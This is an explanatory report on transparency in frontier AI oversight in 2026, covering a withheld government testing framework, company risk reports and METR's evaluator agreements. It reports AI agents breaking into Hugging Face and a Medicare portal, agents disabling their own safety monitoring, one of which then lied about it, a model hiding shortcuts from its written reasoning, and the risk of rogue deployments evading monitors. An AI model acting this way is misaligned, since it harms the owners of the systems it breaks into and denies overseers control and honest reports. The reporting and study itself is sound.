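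In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days. They asked for an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary", which would have let officials publish the procedure while withholding the sensitive thresholds. They also argued that testing needs a basis in statute, and that clear standards would help national security by preserving companies' incentives to build trusted American models.

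The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, more than two dozen organisations signed a letter calling for its release, arguing that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

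### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent the same freedom of information request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six items. Three cover the framework: its full text, the companies taking part or invited to, and the legal authority for it. The other three cover the terms, the companies and the legal authority behind GOLD EAGLE.

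None of the six is a request for test results. Protect Democracy also says in its complaint that it does not want classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds that determine which models are covered. If it won everything it asked for, the public would learn how the government reviews models but not how any model performed.

The group asked the agencies to hurry because, if the requests took months, the rules would already have governed several rounds of new models by the time they were released. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE relied on. FOIA gives an agency ten days to rule on a request for faster treatment. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the lawyer who filed the requests, describes the responses. The cyber office wrote on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days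 because of limited resources, and it did not answer an appeal. The science office replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked her to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the export control bureau had not acknowledged the request, apart from an automated confirmation from the government's FOIA website.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1, a few days before the ordinary limit of 20 working days ran out, and asked the court to order a faster release. Its complaint compared the agencies with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and two outside organisations it had invited in, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. The comparison has limits, since OpenAI decided whom to invite and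 was explaining an attack that was already public. But the government was withholding the procedure for its own reviews, which is less sensitive than the details of an attack.

The government responded quickly to the lawsuit and had sent 132 pages of records by September 15, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Those pages can't have included a readable copy of the framework, because Protect Democracy was still asking for one in a joint report the two sides filed with the court that day.

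Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the group narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The group had dropped its request for lists of the companies taking part. Requesters often narrow a request in the hope of getting the remaining records sooner.

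It did not work. On October 30 the cyber office replied on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding every record it had found, 30 in all, and that it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September. The government attached a Vaughn index, the list that describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives these details:

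| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secrecy statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

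### How strong are the grounds?

The national security claim is the hardest to reconcile with what officials had said before. The October letter warned that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But in August an official had described the framework as unclassified, and Exemption 1 covers only classified information. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document afterwards. Or only some passages may be classified, such as references to the secret thresholds, but then the agencies should be able to release the rest. The White House had also discussed the framework with several AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the warning of grave damage unless the participants had security clearances or saw a less detailed version.

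Exemption 5 fits the draft order much better than the framework. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order, and it includes a discussion between the cyber office and the Office of Legal Counsel about legal powers. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law, and courts routinely protect advice of that kind. The framework seems to be a finished policy rather than advice or a draft. The government also invoked the privileges for presidential communications and for lawyers' advice, and its case for withholding the framework under Exemption 5 may depend on those.

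Protect Democracy had also asked which law allows the executive branch to run these programmes. The only record the government cited on this was the draft order, which is confidential and predates the programmes. This doesn't show that the programmes lack a legal basis, since a voluntary programme may need little specific authority. But legal authority matters much more if companies can't really refuse to take part.

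The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. The Act protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It may well cover some of what companies send to GOLD EAGLE, but it is less clear why it would cover a framework that the government wrote, or the names of organisations that may use a model early.

Whether Exemption 4 covers the emails is harder to decide. The government says it drew the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A developer's customer list is an ordinary business secret that a rival would want. But the emails record which organisations the government decided to clear, and Protect Democracy could argue that this information did not come from the companies. Judges have disagreed about similar mixtures of company information and government decisions. Even if the names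 stay secret, the agencies might be able to release the rest of each email, including any criteria for clearing a partner.

The first email in the index that names trusted partners dates from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could use a frontier model before they had finished the rules for those decisions. They were still sending such emails in mid-September. The index lists no record that sets out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which could mean that companies take part without written terms or that the search missed them.

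As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds. The framework is seven pages long, so the judge could easily read it in private.

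## What do the companies publish, and what do they leave out?

CAISI appears to have stopped publishing assessments of new American models, so most of what outsiders know about the dangers of those models comes from the companies that make them. The companies' system cards and risk reports contain useful and sometimes embarrassing information, but the companies choose most of what goes into them, and readers rarely get the transcripts.

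### System cards and risk reports

A typical system card gives the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, describes its safeguards and summarises any tests by outsiders. Google calls these documents model cards. Companies publish a card when they release a model, so a model that only staff use may never get one.

A risk report covers a company's models together. In its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises reports that explain how its models' abilities, the threats they could pose and its safeguards relate to one another. It also says it will redact sensitive details, for example about its training methods and the organisations it works with. The company published one *Risk Report* (2026) in February and another *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

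The August report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15. It is 186 pages long, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary in his newsletter. The report covers models that deliberately do harm, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave out hacking, but was glad that Anthropic had revealed so much information it was not required to reveal.

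The longest part of the report is about misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for its models. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these, it reasons that:

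risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum of the three results. Mowshowitz accepts this as a way of accounting for the risk but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. Anthropic mostly rates them in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the ratings, which run from "very low" to "high". It found no rating for the harm that unknown, widespread misalignment would cause. Ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied, so the overall rating depends on Anthropic's judgement.

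Much of the argument relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to reason and act without leaving signs that a monitor would notice. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but found several other claims hard to evaluate from outside, including one based on Anthropic's own experiments with hostile training methods. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments, though they can follow the reasoning.

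### How the companies compare

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about a flagship model, including its training data, its risks and its effects on society. The average score was 40, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that big companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

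Elon Musk's company xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last, with 14 points each. A longer Stanford HAI article with the same title reports that neither shared any information about the risks of its models or the steps it took to reduce them.

Some of the differences in score may come from who wrote each report, since a company can point to disclosures that an outsider might miss. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The researchers compiled the other six, including those on Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

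How much a company discloses also seems to depend on who its customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling only to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest, and averaged about five times as many points on questions about how they build their models. Business customers may be in a better position to insist on answers.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not how well it tests. It also covers models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced. The AI Safety Index comes closer to judging safety itself, because a panel of experts grades companies' practices. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+.

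Several developers have released a model before publishing its model card, or without publishing one at all. Google launched an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card came out, a Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that there wasn't one yet because the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch it would not write one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, though its reason is fair if the description is true. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published a card six weeks later, on August 20.

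### An incident that Anthropic redacted in full

A published report can still leave out important evidence. Anthropic asked Claude, its own AI model, to review the misalignment section of the August report, and it published the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude spent 24 minutes on the review, began by acknowledging its conflict of interest, and found the section candid and largely faithful.

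Claude also made three criticisms. It judged one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which Claude considered among the most informative about how well aligned the models are, and argued that the company could have published a less specific account.

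Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Claude's review is weak evidence that the report is sound, because Claude is the company's own product. Its criticism about the missing incident is more useful, because Claude had read the passage and the public can't. Readers now know that a significant piece of evidence exists, but not whether it would make them more or less worried.

### A summary that miscounted a survey

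In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. Someone with only the summary could not have found the error.

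METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. It thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people answering such surveys are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before automating it completely.

METR wrote that, on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It still agreed, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report did not show that. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

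### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the speed of AI research had become a more pressing question, because Anthropic was close to a threshold it had set for itself. Its policy describes two ways to cross that threshold. One is for the company's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to reach double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. In the second case, automation must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubled progress.

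Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year of doubled progress would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

A company has more to do once it says it has crossed the threshold. At that point, Anthropic plans, among other things, to keep logs of all critical AI development and have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports.

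In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic also gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

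In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Other public estimates appeared in the following months. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included one, about six weeks before *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed it. METR published another in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

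| Document | Who can read it | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Anyone | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August risk report, private version | METR and anyone else Anthropic allows | Just below 2, with more than 2 "plausible" |
| Opus 5.5 system card, about late September | Anyone | At least 1.5 |
| METR's November assessment | Anyone, with redactions | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

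The figures describe slightly different dates and use different methods, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic's public sentence was also consistent with its central estimate. But the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, except that 1.97 is below the threshold. Readers of the private version could see that Anthropic might already be over the threshold, and the public version left that out. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, so it presumably chose not to remove the comparison.

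Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X to METR's November findings. In the remarks Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He did not explain in those remarks why the public and private versions expressed different degrees of doubt.

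Anthropic later moved closer to the private wording. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded from the published documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

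The public sentence could also mislead readers about what was doubling. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and the two can differ greatly. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him.

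Cotra started from the rate of progress and estimated how much faster people would have to work to double it. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to make up the difference. She assumed that they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and her simple model weights the two equally, so labour would have to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. These assumptions are rough, but they show that someone who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic's staff worked less than twice as fast could be badly wrong.

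Mowshowitz was not surprised by any of this. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly for some time that their research was accelerating, and people who had to revise their views in November had ignored them. His point is fair about the general direction but applies less well to the threshold, which needs a number.

### Reports that arrive late

A risk report can be out of date before anyone outside has checked it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the February report, and its companion review examined that report as it stood on April 27. Both reviews apply only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the August report about a month after its July 15 cut-off date. METR gave its judgement on the research section on November 5, sixteen weeks after the cut-off.

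Some of that delay came from careful work, since METR needed time to examine the evidence. But an acceleration threshold is supposed to give early warning. If the pace of progress really has doubled, a model can become outdated twice as quickly, while the review takes just as long.

Companies can also be slow to read their own records. Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests that should have been isolated from the internet. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started to review its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No one needed to hide the incidents to keep the public uninformed, because the evidence was in logs that the company had not examined closely enough.

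Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents, and that they were not evidence of "misaligned goals". It later retreated from that letter, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whom *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. Casar's letter shows why the misconfiguration is an incomplete explanation. In one case, the model Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The misconfiguration explains how the model could access the internet, but not why it came to that wrong conclusion.

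OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". During those months, officials could not look for any harm or warn anyone.

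### Models that only staff use

The August report revealed that Anthropic had a model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared more powerful than the company's best public model. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

How much more capable Model 2 is depends on the test. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8% on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's general index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's normal progress. Anthropic published both scores, but a company that wanted to play down such a model could publish the index score alone.

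Leaving out internal models would also have hidden much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived. That interpretation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Brinsa notes that the useful date for a model that never goes on sale is the day most employees could start using it, and the public normally never learns that date.

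Silence about internal models matters even if they never reach a customer, because staff may use them to write code, analyse safety tests or help train the next model. A flaw could then spread to products the public uses. Anthropic covers internal models in its risk report partly by choice. Its framework for complying with the law is separate, and Calvin complained that it has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework, saying the company needs flexibility.

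### Failures the companies reported themselves

Anthropic also disclosed unflattering information about itself in the August report. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and Claude's review added that senior staff had argued both for and against the change. The company admitted that it had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let agents work unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected the company to publish them all. He acknowledges that his favourable verdict depends on Anthropic not having silently omitted the worst.

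In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training mistake that bears directly on the value of transcripts. While training a model not to take shortcuts, Google accidentally also applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model wrote down before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone reading the logs. But the model had partly learned not to mention shortcuts, and the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

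Outsiders could not have found that error from a system card that gave only the 61% figure. Google had to measure the hidden shortcuts separately and choose to publish an unflattering result.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On October 20 it described two newer cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

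Admissions like these deserve more trust than good news, because a company has little reason to invent them. But the public can't tell from a list of 19 incidents how many others OpenAI found and left off, or how many agent runs it searched. Without those numbers, a longer list next year could mean that the agents got worse, or only that OpenAI looked harder.

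## What may invited evaluators see, and what may they tell the public?

An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs could count the incidents the company left off its list. Several developers now let outside evaluators examine such evidence, and in return they keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Depending on the agreement, a developer may be able to remove passages, edit the text or block publication. METR discloses many of its terms, so readers can compare them.

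### How the terms vary

Payment varies least, because METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore manage without the companies' money, but it still needs their records to do this work.

Control over the text varies much more. In September 2026, METR (2026) summarised its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one member of staff, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the text for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR therefore stood behind the wording, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed or took out.

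Readers can trace the changes more easily in METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR explained the differences in an appendix and recommended the original.

An evaluator can also check whether a company's redactions are reasonable if it sees the redacted text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. The February 2026 report had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers may not notice when a company leaves out evidence without marking the omission.

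METR's principles for risk assessments, published on October 14, 2026, let it tell readers whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report followed, on different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of the misalignment section, dated October 20. For the review of the research section, 16 days later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

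The October review came out, so Anthropic did not use its veto. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because the evaluator knows the company could block the whole document over one sentence. If a company does use its veto, there may be no public sign that the review existed.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February–March 2026 | Their most capable internal models, and information on how staff used and monitored AI | Could leave unnamed or withhold its own non-public information, but could not block the report |
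| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could edit the text, subject to METR's approval |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal research data and about 15 interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Could redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

### A pilot that companies could leave unnoticed

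METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assesses whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

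METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public information could appear in a public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit its reports for approval.

A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved any information for publication, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Outsiders therefore know only that the four named companies stayed, and can't tell whether a fifth left because it disliked what METR was finding. The option to withdraw also gave the four some leverage, since METR would have lost part of its evidence if one of them had left.

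METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Dropping weak claims is normal editorial practice. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because a customer or regulator might well want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

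The companies removed from METR's report a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. METR did not mark these removals individually because it judged that its conclusions did not depend on the details. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader could take this to mean that the companies had removed almost nothing.

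### Why Anthropic lets evaluators in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether each company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

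Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions an industry pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That wording would allow a company to keep its promise by working with an auditor that publishes nothing.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help people misuse its models and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators can examine this material privately and then publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. The company hopes they will come to understand its systems as well as it does. It also expects them to be independent, which includes owning no shares in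 the company.

Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, which can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and, in its headline, that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

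Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Secrecy makes tests harder to repeat, because only someone with similar access can rerun a test on an unreleased model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

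METR began assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research before that announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and published their findings a week later. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over those eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

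Brinsa reports that the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. It controlled its own methods and conclusions.

Anthropic also narrowed the project partway through. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR reported the change, so readers at least know they are missing what could have been an important finding. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

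METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR was less sure how far it extends to messier work.

Part of the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's general index of ability, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

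That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, as the best models already score close to the maximum.

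### Which findings can a reader recompute?

The published charts include scores for unreleased models, so a reader can refit the trend and see how the result changes with a different starting date or without some of the models. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier system card put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests to check those models' scores.

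The other main findings rely more heavily on METR's judgement:

| Finding | What a reader can do | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast | Fit the trend again with other assumptions | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, and the dates it gave for them |
| Overall progress was about twice as fast | Compare this with the benchmark trend | METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic redacted |
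| AI caused about 80% of the increase | Work out what it would imply | METR's subjective estimate |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase | Very little | METR's reading of internal figures |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration | Very little | An analysis that Anthropic redacted |

The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the increase matters because Anthropic's threshold requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of any doubling. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. If AI caused only 40%, it would be 1.6 times the old one, and other factors would explain most of the acceleration.

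Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

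Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss publicly. The kinds it could not discuss included important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

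Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. But even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. After seeing everything, METR still would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, a range hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 it got from benchmarks alone. The two ranges measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the hidden evidence did not remove much of the doubt.

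The result also surprised people at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This is some reason to trust METR's judgement, because its staff were not simply confirming what they already believed.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR was able to show more of its evidence when it investigated a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It based the investigation on about 1,300 transcripts and published its findings on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

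In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) uses the investigation as an example of how evaluators should work. She argues that readers will generally have to trust that METR isn't lying, but should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, and tells anyone who reads it carefully that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

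METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. If it used AI models to sort through the transcripts, as the mention of prompts suggests, the wording of those prompts could have affected its findings. Cotra blames the gaps in such reports on limited staff time and the need to work around redactions of commercial secrets.

The subject matter probably explains much of the difference from the November assessment. Evidence of what some agents did during a break-in is embarrassing, but a rival can't do much with it. Measurements of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving could help a rival directly, and they are also the best evidence of how quickly AI is speeding up research. OpenAI had another reason to be open in August, because the public already knew about the break-in and wanted an explanation.

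Cotra argues more broadly that it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims, because most of companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators produce and publish much more evidence. One benefit is that companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Competitors could also use the same documents to develop AI faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

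### Could a company mislead its evaluators?

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

The November assessment shows how this might happen, though there is no sign that it did. Anthropic supplied the scores for unreleased models and could turn down requests for other data. A company in its position might prefer a low estimate, because crossing the threshold brings extra duties, or a high one, because investors like fast progress. It could push the estimate in either direction by sharing some records readily and others slowly, without saying anything false.

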